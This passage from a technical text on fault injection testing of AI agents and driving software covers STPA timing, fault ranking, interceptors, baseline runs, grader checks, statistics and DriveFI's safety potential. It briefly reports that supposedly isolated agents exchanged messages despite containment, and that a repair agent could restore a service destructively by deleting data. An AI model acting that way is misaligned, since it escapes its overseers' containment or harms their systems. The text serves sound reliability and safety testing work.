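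Doshi and colleagues answered their what-if questions by analysis instead. They wrote a formal model of the tools and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without restrictions, the program quickly found leaks of private data. With the restrictions, it found none. This result holds for the formal model but may not hold for real software.

The last stage of STPA is hard to apply to learned controllers. In that stage, analysts ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and the answer is often that it has an incorrect model of the situation. Engineers can look for such a mistake in ordinary code, but they can rarely find it by inspecting a trained network. They may know that a routine booking for a patient with chest pain would be dangerous, but not which inputs would cause the network to make one.

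### Using STPA to time the faults

An early study used STPA to decide when to inject faults. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested a 2018 version of openpilot, a driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They ran it in a simulator and described the traffic situation with two quantities:

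headway time = distance to the car ahead ÷ own speed

relative speed = own speed − speed of the car ahead

A positive relative speed means the car is closing in. The team treated a headway time of about two to three seconds as the safe minimum and worked out which commands would be unsafe in each situation.

| Headway time | Relative speed | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | Zero or negative | None |
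| Below the minimum | Positive | Accelerating, or failing to brake |
| Above the minimum | Zero or negative | Braking, or failing to accelerate |
| Above the minimum | Positive | Accelerating, or failing to brake |

The injector waited until the car was in one of the dangerous situations and then corrupted data from the camera, the radar or the car's own sensors. For comparison, the team injected the same faults at random times. A run counted as hazardous if the car got too close to the one ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

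| | Timing from STPA | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled faults | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Applied faults | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per applied fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per scheduled fault | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert to the driver | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues concluded that timing from STPA covered hazards better, because a larger share of the applied faults led to a hazard. But random timing found more hazards in the same number of runs, and more than twice as many that came without an alert. A third of the faults timed by STPA were never applied because the situation meant to trigger them did not arise.

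The faults in this comparison differed in duration as well as timing. A fault timed by STPA ended when the dangerous situation ended, whereas a random fault continued until the end of the run. The difference in duration may explain some of the extra hazards.

STPA timing would have done better if the team had first checked the baseline runs and skipped any fault whose situation never arose. This check would have avoided 1,962 runs of about four and a half minutes each, or roughly six days of computing. Even with the check, the 877 hazards without an alert are a good reason to inject some faults at random.

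### Incident records and published lists

Faults taken from incident records have the advantage of having really happened. For example, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) gathered 13,602 closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 widely used software projects and analysed 385 faults by hand. The faults affected tool use, memory, orchestration and the environment in which the agents ran, and the resulting failures rarely stayed within one component.

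The tester goes through such records and notes which component was at fault in each incident, what it did wrong, under what conditions and with what result. The tester then groups similar incidents and reproduces at least one from each group at the same interface.

Incident records are biased towards problems that someone noticed, and accepted code changes are biased towards problems that someone could fix, so both probably contain many crashes and few silent failures. For example, a patient who gets a plausible but wrong urgency rating is unlikely to report it to the software's developers. Records also go out of date when a developer replaces the model.

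Fault lists drawn from research literature can include faults that nobody has yet reported in deployed systems, but they rarely show how common each fault is. They can also favor faults that researchers find easy to inject. MCP-Injector provides a ready-made list for agents that use tools, and MAS-FIRE provides one for teams of agents.

Yu and colleagues' survey also compared the failures that studies had documented with the faults that existing tools could inject. The tools it listed did not cover 21 of the 57 types of failure across the survey's six layers. They covered all ten types in the model layer but only five of the eleven in the platform layer, which schedules jobs and allocates computing resources.

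For example, five of the tools could flip bits in graphics processors and other AI chips, but none could make a chip run out of memory. Yet one study in the survey attributed 65% of failures specific to deep learning to graphics processors running out of memory. None of the listed tools could inject the configuration mistakes that appear in three of the layers, though testers can still introduce some of these mistakes by putting a wrong value in a configuration file. The survey ends in 2024, so newer tools may have closed some of the gaps.

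A published list can also serve as a checklist for a campaign. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues this way for teams of agents that help commanders plan and coordinate operations. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes, grouped into poor specification, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the work. The campaign should cover all 14, and an STPA sketch of the team can help testers choose which handovers between agents to corrupt.

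Richard and colleagues propose this method but do not test it. Covering all 14 modes would show that the campaign was broad, but a single example of each mode could be too mild to cause trouble. The taxonomy may also lack failures specific to military work.

### Making the faults realistic

Even a fault worth testing can be injected in an unrealistic form. Yu and colleagues warn that most fault injection tools for AI chips imitate hardware faults in software or simulation, which may not capture the physical processes behind real faults. The results may therefore not carry over to real hardware.

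The openpilot study illustrates the problem with images. The team simulated rain as streaks over a blurred, lower-contrast picture, and fog as blurred noise with lower contrast. With faults timed by STPA, rain led to a hazard in 130 of 140 runs and fog in none of 139. The lane detection program may have worked well in fog, or the artificial fog may have been too easy, and only a comparison with images of real fog could show which.

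With language models, invented errors tend to be too obvious. If a tester replaces the urgency rating with a random word, the test shows only whether the next component checks the format. Richard and colleagues suggest that the tester instead alter a recorded correct output to match a known failure mode, or replay a wrong output from an earlier run.

Replayed errors are more realistic because the system produced them, but they are limited to failures that someone has already seen. Altered outputs can test failures that no one has seen yet, but the rest of the text may reveal the change. If the model's summary describes crushing chest pain and the tester changes only the rating to "routine", the next component can detect the contradiction. A model that had misjudged the case might also have left out the chest pain.

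### The number of combinations

Yu and colleagues note that most tools inject one fault in one layer at a time, although several faults can occur together in practice. Testing combinations quickly becomes expensive. Twenty faults give 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 triples. Suppose the tester runs each on 100 tasks and repeats each task ten times because the language model's output varies:

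| Faults at once | Combinations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20,000 |
| Two | 190 | 190,000 |
| Three | 1,140 | 1,140,000 |

At four and a half minutes per run, as in the openpilot study, testing the pairs alone would take one computer almost 600 days. The table also includes only one version of each fault. With three strengths per fault, each pair has nine versions, so the number of runs needed to test the pairs rises from 190,000 to 1.71 million.

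Testers can save runs by grouping similar faults and testing one from each group, but similar-looking cases can differ greatly in importance. In an example from Richard and colleagues, an AI system proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A method that groups actions by type would put both reassignments in the same group and might test only the harmless one.

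Combinatorial testing saves runs by changing many settings at once, so that every pair of settings occurs together in at least one run. For 20 faults that are either on or off, eight configurations are enough. However, most would contain around ten faults, and the system might fail so badly that nobody could tell which pair was responsible. The method is better suited to design choices, such as how a team of agents is organised. It also assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting factors. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for agents.

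To test fewer pairs, the tester can use the what-if table to combine each fault with the failure of its safeguard. If the booking tool falsely reports success, the missing text message may alert the patient. A failed text message does no harm as long as the booking is real. But if a false report of success comes with a false text message, the patient waits for an appointment that does not exist. The tester can run each of these pairs once per task and repeat only those that look dangerous. Automated search can also use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones.

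### Ranking the faults

A list that is still too long needs to be ranked. FMEA teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. According to the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, teams then choose a cut-off and act on the failures above it. The review covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA.

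These are possible scores for three faults in the triage assistant:

| Fault | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated guideline | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Late reply from the booking tool | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |
| Another patient's record | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |

With a cut-off of 70, the team would test the late reply, which might cause a double booking, but not the mix-up of records, which could kill someone.

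Shebl and colleagues explain that multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, likelihood and detection give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second, although the second failure was already much more severe.

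The radiotherapy centre's analysis also gave each failure a three-digit code, with severity as the first digit, likelihood as the second and difficulty of detection as the third. Sorting by such a code would put the mix-up of records at the top of the triage list. But a slightly more severe fault would always outrank a far more common one.

The scores are often guesses. The hospital teams in the study by Shebl and colleagues expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. For a learned component, a tester can replace some of the guesswork by running the model on labelled cases and counting its errors. The resulting error rate holds only for the mix of cases in the test, and may be much higher for a rare group of patients.

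Ranking can still save a lot of work. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a what-if study that found 102 risks, where the top 20 recommendations were judged to cover about 75% of the estimated risk. But that percentage comes from the same kind of estimates as the ranking. Ranking faults one by one also undervalues those that do harm only in combination, such as the failure of a safeguard. A tester can reduce these problems by testing every fault with very high severity, whatever the product of its scores, and a random sample of the faults below the cut-off.

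## Injecting a fault and measuring its effect

Once testers have chosen a fault, they have to decide where to introduce it. To imitate a damaged camera, for example, they could flip bits in the memory that holds the image, black out part of the image, or delete a car from the detector's output.

### Injection points

The table lists the main injection points, from the lowest level of the system to the highest.

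| Injection point | What a fault there represents | What it costs | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in memory | Radiation or a failing chip | Access to the memory, and many runs, because many flips change little | Design mistakes and wrong inputs |
| Sensor data | A dirty lens, bad weather or stale data | A recording or simulator, and work to make the damage realistic | Mistakes that a model makes on good data |
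| A component's output | Any mistake by that component | Little: the tester edits a number or a list | How often the component makes that mistake |
| A prompt | An unclear request, missing context or a wrong tool description | Little, apart from checking what the new wording means | Faults that arise later in the task |
| A tool reply | An outage, a slow service or wrong data | A program between the agent and its tools | Damage inside the tool, such as a half-finished booking |
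| A message between agents | A lost message, or a mistake by the sender | A program between the agents, and runs of the whole team | A sender that believes its own mistake and repeats it later |

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) injected faults at the lowest level by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a language model. They flipped two because the memory of modern graphics processors can correct a single flipped bit. The damaged weight stayed in place for the whole run. They did 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, including more than 2,400 without a fault. On HomeBench, where a model controls household devices, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. This method requires access to the model's weights, so testers cannot use it on a model that they can reach only through a company's servers.

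In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) describe tests that corrupted lidar data and the messages between a vehicle's subsystems. The tests exposed software that accepted stale data or failed when the clock jumped backwards. In their experience, such tests often find defects that extensive field testing has missed. Recorded sensor data is enough to find a software crash, but finding out what happens next on the road requires a simulator or a real vehicle, because a recording stays the same whether or not the car brakes.

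Editing a component's output avoids the work of imitating a sensor, and researchers often inject faults into a car's perception system this way. But the edit may leave out other effects of a real fault. For example, a detector that misses one car in fog would probably also report the other cars with less confidence.

A tester can change several parts of a prompt. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters one source of information at a time, such as the user's request, the context or the tool descriptions, by removing something, adding something irrelevant or making something incorrect. Some prompt tests only reword the request, as when *ReliabilityBench* (2026) swaps synonyms and changes date formats. Rewording can affect the result even though it is not a fault. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study of 53 tasks in which harmless formatting changes moved accuracy by a median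 of 7.5 percentage points. A tester who injects a wrong fact into a prompt should therefore also try a harmless rewording of similar size for comparison.

A tester who injects faults into tool replies has to decide whether the real tool should still run. ReliabilityBench returns some error messages without calling the tool, but for other faults it calls the tool and then alters the reply. If the tool books appointments, only the second method books one. Jarmak showed why this matters by stopping a program just after it asked to merge a code change but before it recorded the result. When the program restarted, it asked for the merge again and reported success. A test that blocked the original request would have missed the duplicate request.

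The same fault, injected between agents, can represent very different problems. For example, *MA-Mesh* (2026) corrupts the work that one agent hands to the next to represent both invented content and transmission errors.

### The consequence of an error, but not its cause

Injecting an error at an interface shows what the error leads to, but not what would cause it in practice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the network underneath a team of agents in 3,600 runs and recorded what the receiving agent noticed. They found that network faults and the symptoms that followed were only loosely connected. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Timeouts also came from lost data, broken connections and several other faults. In 36% of all runs, the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked.

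Injecting an effect instead of each of its possible causes can save a lot of work. If a timeout has six possible causes, one injected timeout shows how the agents respond to all of them, provided that nothing else goes wrong at the same time. But a real cause may have several effects. An overheating processor might slow down a detector and also corrupt its output, and a test that injects only the delay would miss the combination.

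Interface injection also cannot show how often the error will happen. The chance of a failure through a particular error is

P(failure through this error) = P(error) × P(failure given the error).

Injection estimates only how often the system fails when the fault is present. If the triage assistant mishandles 40% of urgent cases when it receives an outdated guideline, and it receives one in 1 of every 1,000 urgent cases, the outdated guideline causes 4 failures in 10,000 urgent cases. The figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from another source, such as the assistant's logs.

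Testers who want to study the cause can put a defect into the code instead. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) used a language model to write such defects for OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. The study warns against changing too much, because a defect that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small one that lets it keep running with inconsistent data.

### A simple interceptor

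To inject faults at an interface, testers usually put a small program between two components. This interceptor receives each message and passes it on, sometimes after changing it.

```
triggered = false
remaining = 0

function intercept(message, context):
    if not triggered and trigger(context):
        triggered = true
        remaining = duration
    delivered = message
    if remaining > 0:
        delivered = change(message)
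        remaining = remaining - 1
    log(context, message, delivered)
    return delivered
```

To test the outdated guideline, the tester could write a `trigger` that is true when the retrieval program first returns a guideline, and a `change` that swaps in last year's version. A `duration` of 1 makes the fault transient, and a very large number makes it permanent. `change` can also imitate a slow reply by waiting before it returns the message, or a lost reply by returning nothing. The log keeps both versions so the tester can check that they differ. If the guideline has not changed since last year, the two versions are identical and the run contains no fault.

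The system should not be able to read the log of injected faults, since an agent that can read it could learn which replies are false. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps this log separate from the ordinary record of each run.

Interceptors can have bugs, so Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran a self-test on every task before collecting data. The test checked that clean runs contained no faults and that each fault fired exactly once, at or after the planned step. It also checked that a corrupted value kept its type and left the tool's own data intact. Jarmak also recommends testing a version of the system with a known weakness. If that version passes, the interceptor is probably missing its target.

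Testers can use a ready-made tool for some of this work. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, which wraps an existing team of agents. The developer marks where agents call a model, use a tool, or send or receive a message. A configuration file then specifies the faults, such as a delay, a dropped message, a timeout or a malformed reply.

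The tool also records a trace, a structured history of every step in the run. An altered step appears in the same position as in a normal run, with a label that describes the fault. This makes it easy to put the two traces side by side, but the developer still has to compare them. The tool does not yet inject faults into agents' memory.

### Baseline runs

Baseline runs should pass through the same interceptor, with a `change` that returns each message unaltered. Otherwise, the tester cannot separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the interceptor, which might slow or reformat messages.

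Nascimento and colleagues did the baseline runs of their crossing experiment with the corruption module off. Runs with the module on but making no changes could have shown whether the module itself reduced the distance between vehicles.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used three conditions: no interceptor, an interceptor that changed nothing, and an interceptor that injected faults. Their interceptor, MCP-Injector, works with a common standard for connecting language models to tools and added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each tool call. None of 18 comparisons between the two fault-free conditions showed a significant difference in quality after correction for the number of tests. One setup scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower out of 10 with the interceptor in place, so the interceptor may have had a slight effect there.

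### Judging the outcome

The obvious measure of a fault's effect is whether the system completed its task, but the tester has to define success carefully. One of the agents tested by Iannillo and colleagues had to convert units with a tool. It did every conversion from memory and never called the tool, so the injected faults could not affect it, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. That score is fine if the user only wants the answer, but misleading if the test is about the tool.

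A safety margin measures how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance to another car. It can reveal a fault's effect when failures are too rare to count. It needs a second measure, because a car that stops in the middle of the road may still keep a large distance from everything in front of it.

To measure recovery, Jarmak recommends timing how long the system takes to detect the fault, to resume useful work and to reach a stable speed. Testers should also count missing and duplicated actions. If they stop timing when a crashed program restarts, they measure only the restart, not the recovery. When they inject the same fault repeatedly, they should keep the results in order, because the third outage may last longer than the first.

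A fault can increase a system's output even when its success rate barely changes. In the HomeBench runs by Rubey and colleagues, the average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens (fragments of words), but a few runs caused most of the increase. Across the study's three benchmarks, 96% of the extra tokens came from runs in which the model repeated one token until it reached a limit, so the median is worth reporting beside the mean. A drop in the number of turns can also reflect failure. On another benchmark, faulty runs took 5.1% fewer turns, apparently because some ended early without completing the task.

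The rate of silent failures depends on whether the tester divides by all failures or by all faulted runs. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,722 silent failures. These were 20.7% of the failures with complete records, which measures how often a failure comes without warning, and 15.6% of all faulted runs with complete records, which measures how often a fault leads to a silent failure.

Testers also need to count false alarms. In Kraishan's runs without injected faults, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time, partly because the tools produced genuine errors. An agent that reports a problem after a fault is injected may therefore not have noticed that fault.

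### Checking an automatic grader

Ordinary code can easily check some outcomes, such as whether the appointment exists in the calendar. For others, such as whether an agent noticed a problem, testers often use a language model as a grader, and they should compare its judgements with those of people.

Simple agreement can make a grader look better than it is. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree about 10. They agree on 90%, but each of them passes 90% of the items, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

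κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kraishan's grader was given a tool call, its result and the agent's next words, but not whether the run contained a fault. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the grader's labels. Kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.47 with three categories, but rose to 0.69 with two, which recorded only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan used the two categories for the analysis.

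A sample for checking the grader needs plenty of failures. If only 2% of runs fail, a random sample of 100 will contain about two failures, and if the grader misses one, its measured detection rate drops from 100% to 50%. Testers can include extra failures and adjust for them when estimating overall accuracy.

Testers should also check the grader's accuracy separately on clean and faulted runs. A grader that misses 10% of the failures in clean runs but 30% in faulted runs would make the fault's effect look smaller than it is.

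### A paired comparison of 100 tasks

Suppose testers run the triage assistant on 100 cases without a fault and on the same 100 cases with an outdated guideline. It succeeds on 80 cases without the fault and 68 with it.

| | Faulted run succeeds | Faulted run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The 82 cases with the same result in both runs do not help to show whether the fault makes failure more likely. The evidence is in the 18 cases that changed, 15 to failure and 3 to success. If the fault had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, as with tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3:

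p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.008,

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 18 cases. Such an uneven split would be rare by chance, so the fault probably lowers the success rate. The estimated drop is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 20.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some cases are hard with or without the fault. If the testers treated the 80 and the 68 as results from unrelated sets of cases, a standard two-proportion test would give p ≈ 0.05.

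### When clean runs disagree with each other

A language model's output varies, so the same case can succeed on one run and fail on the next. McNemar's test allows for this, as long as each case counts once, because random changes turn successes into failures as often as they turn failures into successes. The tester still cannot attribute each of the 15 new failures to the fault.

Zhou and colleagues report clean-conditional loss, the share of successful clean runs whose faulted partner fails. In the example it is 15/80, or about 19%. A fault with no effect could produce a similar loss: if every case succeeded on 80% of runs, the expected loss would be 20%. But about 16 of the 20 cases that failed in the clean run would then be expected to succeed in the faulted run, whereas only 3 did in the example.

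Testers can run the clean condition twice to find out how much the results vary without a fault. If 8 of the 80 successful cases fail in the second clean run, about 8 of the 15 failures in the faulted runs would probably have happened anyway.

Accounting for the variation between clean runs made a large difference in Kraishan's study. An agent counted as having recovered if the faulted run left the tools' data in the same state as a clean run, but two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that figure, to 39.9%. The results for timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values were within the normal variation.

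The initial tests of llmmas-otel would have benefited from the same comparison. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single step by one second and measured the change in total running time. In a small demonstration with two agents, runs took 1.05 to 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger team of agents that writes software, runs took an average of 48 seconds longer after a delayed model call and 59 seconds longer after a delayed message. The median increases in ChatDev were much smaller, about 14 and 7 seconds.

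Seyedghorban and colleagues think the delay cascaded through later steps. This could have happened if the delay caused timeouts or retries, but a one-second pause has no obvious way to change what the models write. ChatDev's running time also varies without any fault, and the study does not compare one set of baseline runs with another, so much of the 48 and 59 seconds could be due to chance.

Jarmak suggests at least three runs per condition and advises testers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Repeating the same cases reduces the uncertainty from the model's randomness, but only new cases show whether the result holds for other patients. Ten runs on each of 100 cases are not 1,000 independent results. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs.

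### Scheduled and applied faults

Suppose testers schedule a fault in 200 runs, but it is applied in only 150, and 60 of those fail. The failure rate is 30% of scheduled faults (60/200) but 40% of applied faults (60/150). The 40% rate is the better estimate of the fault's effect once it is applied. Testers should report both rates and explain why 50 faults were never applied.

Some scheduled faults never fire, which can distort comparisons between faults. In Kraishan's study, timeouts fired in 99% of the runs where they were scheduled, but missing-tool faults fired in only 71%, because some agents never called the missing tool. Measuring harm per scheduled fault would therefore make missing tools look less harmful than they are.

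Runs that receive the fault may also differ from those that do not. Iannillo and colleagues scheduled faults in 450 runs, but 55 received none. In 29 of the 55, the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26, the interceptor selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. Task scores fell by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% when the 55 are excluded. But the fault-free versions of the 55 had scored lower than those of the rest, so the 55 were not a random sample. Researchers should therefore compare each run that received a fault with the fault-free run of the same task.

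The mix of faults that fire can also differ from the mix the tester planned. In the same study, intermittent faults were 8% of the planned mix but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired. The median run had two tool calls, and an intermittent fault had at most a 10% chance of firing on each. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about intermittent faults.

When every step has the same probability of a fault, longer tasks can look more fragile only because they receive more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the probability per step. At 10% per step, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has a 65% chance. The effect of a false tool reply also depends on whether the agent sees contradicting evidence before it acts, which *SSCBench* (2026) examines.

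### When no run fails

If a system never fails in n runs, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure probability of p per run, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. With one failure in n runs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

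Koopman and Wagner use this reasoning to show how hard it is to prove a self-driving car safe by driving it. New York taxis had one crash with a death or serious injury per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about three times as far, 401.4 million miles, without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Koopman and Wagner call this figure optimistic because it assumes that crashes are independent and that the test miles resemble normal driving.

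The bound does not hold in several common situations:

- The runs are not independent. If a simulator gives the same result every time, 3,000 repeats of one run are worth a single run.
- The test cases differ from those in real use. A clean record on simple cases says little about patients with several illnesses.
- The system changes. After a repair or a new model version, the count has to start again.
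- The grader misses failures. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n.
- The fault was not applied in some runs. These do not count towards n.

Even when it holds, the bound limits only the failure rate given the injected fault, under the conditions of the test.

### Simulation, staging and live systems

Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) point out in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* that fault injection can begin as soon as a simulation exists. A deterministic simulator can also repeat a run exactly, whereas Koopman and Wagner found that reproducing a test on real robots can be practically impossible.

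A staging environment is a copy of the real system without real users. It runs the real software, so it can reveal problems that a simulator's designers left out, such as two programs that handle dates differently. But it usually has less traffic and tidier data than the live system. Iannillo and colleagues intend MCP-Injector only for staging.

A live system has real traffic and data, but faults there can harm real people. A sensible order is to explore many faults in simulation, repeat the important ones in staging, and inject a fault into the live system only if it could not do serious harm. An outdated guideline in a live triage assistant could do serious harm, so the practice could instead inject that fault into a second assistant that receives copies of real requests but cannot make real bookings.

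### Chaos engineering, containment and stopping

Chaos engineering is the practice of regularly running fault injection experiments, often on live services. Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft have adopted it, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025). Engineers first define normal behaviour in measurable terms, such as 99% of bookings going through within five seconds. They predict that this will remain true during a certain fault, then inject the fault and watch the measurements. If the prediction is wrong, they change the system and repeat the experiment.

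Most chaos engineering tools test whether servers and networks withstand a fault. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) notes that these tools do not measure how an AI agent responds to the fault. The response matters when the agent's job is to repair the servers, because the agent could restore the service in a harmful way, such as by deleting data. The study's framework therefore injects a fault and scores the agent's response.

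Engineers who inject a fault into a live system need to limit how far its effects can spread. They can expose only a small share of the traffic to the fault, inject one fault at a time and put a time limit on it. They must be able to turn the fault off even if the system under test stops working. Agents need further limits because they can send emails, spend money and change files. Using test accounts and blocking outgoing messages help, but testers should check that these safeguards work. METR, for example, discovered that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages.

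Recovery can also be dangerous. Jarmak cites research on cloud incidents in which the attempt to recover did more damage than the original fault. An automatic retry, for example, might book a hundred appointments. Testers should therefore keep watching the system after they remove the fault.

Testers should write down before the experiment what will make them stop. A safety rule might end it as soon as one real patient receives a wrong booking or more than 2% of requests fail. Testers also need a rule for how many cases to run. If they check the p-value after every ten cases and stop once it falls below 0.05, they will wrongly report an effect in more than 5% of experiments where the fault has none. They can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance, or by using a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

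## Testing vehicles and searching for rare dangerous faults

Most faults injected at random into a driving system do no harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues ran NVIDIA's driving software through three simulated highway scenarios and flipped one or two random bits in the graphics processor's calculations during each run. In 2,400 runs, 1.9% of the faults changed a command to the throttle, brake or steering. None led to a hazard, which the team defined as coming within 1 metre of the obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. Another 7.35% of the faults made the software crash or hang, but the team did not count these as hazards because it expected backup systems to take over.

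Each scenario took almost three days to test. Finding the rare faults that cause accidents therefore requires either a lot of computing time or a way to predict which faults are worth injecting. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and Cyriac, 2019) describes an earlier tool that could inject faults anywhere between a simulated car's sensors and its controls. That tool's successor, DriveFI, also predicts which faults are dangerous.

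### Why most faults do no harm

Driving software recalculates its commands so often that a brief error has little time to affect the vehicle. Jha and colleagues put the rate for production systems at 60 to 100 times a second. At 60 times a second, a throttle command that is wrong for one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time.

The crossing experiment by Nascimento and colleagues shows how much a fault's duration matters. In half of the test conditions, the simulator determined separately for each 14.5-millisecond cycle whether to corrupt the perception data. Even a 15-second run has about 1,000 cycles, so almost all of these runs contained some corruption. The odds of a collision in these runs were 2.3 times the baseline. In the other half, any corruption lasted for the whole run. Only about one in five of these runs contained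 any, yet the odds for the whole group were 3.9 times the baseline. If the runs without corruption behaved like baseline runs, roughly 20% of the runs with lasting corruption must have ended in a collision.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, masks other errors. A common method, the Kalman filter, picks a value between each new measurement and a prediction based on earlier ones, so one wild reading moves the estimate only part of the way. Tracking software also keeps a vehicle on record when the detector briefly misses it. NVIDIA's system had a separate network for detecting drivable space as a further safeguard. Deleting obstacles or lane markings did less damage there than in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that lacked such a network.

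The control software then smooths the commands and corrects their effects. When Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command for 30 camera frames in a row, NVIDIA's car sped up, but the software detected the higher speed and compensated by braking. In an Apollo run, 30 wrong throttle values caused a hazard because they came when the car no longer had enough time to stop.

Many errors are harmless because nothing is nearby to hit. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) connected a car's embedded computer to a simulator and dropped 10% of the camera frames. The car completed 94% of its runs behind another vehicle and 89% of its tight turns, but only 55% of its overtaking manoeuvres. A tester who had tried only the first two would have thought the fault fairly mild.

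### Safety potential and critical faults

DriveFI looks for moments when the car has little room for error. It measures this room as the safety potential δ:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

The safe distance, d_safe, is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance, d_stop, is how far it travels before stopping if it brakes as hard as is comfortable. DriveFI calculates δ = d_safe − d_stop both forwards and sideways, and treats the lane edges as obstacles. The car is safe if both values of δ are positive.

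A fault f is critical if the car is safe without it and unsafe with it:

δ > 0 and δ̂_do(f) ≤ 0.

The hat marks a predicted value, and do(f) means that the fault f is forced to happen. Requiring δ to be positive before the fault excludes situations that were already dangerous, so the test doesn't count danger that the fault didn't cause.

In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) with the throttle at 0.2 of its maximum. Another driver moves into its lane, and the safety potential falls from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command to 0.6. The car accelerates, the safety potential drops below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a collision.

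A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a is 5 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 112 metres. Gaining 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres to this distance, which is the whole margin. Before the other driver changed lanes, the margin was 20 metres, and the car would have had to gain 2.9 metres per second to use it up.

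If the extra throttle adds 1.5 metres per second squared of acceleration, the wrong command has to last 0.2 seconds in the dangerous moment and almost 2 seconds in the earlier one. The software in the example recalculates 30 times a second, so the command has to be wrong for about 6 cycles in the dangerous moment and 58 in the earlier one. On these assumptions, a single wrong cycle would not be enough even in the dangerous moment, unless the other car was still closing the gap.

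### Predicting the effect of a fault

Simulating every fault at every moment would take far too long, so DriveFI estimates the effects with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables whose arrows point to it.
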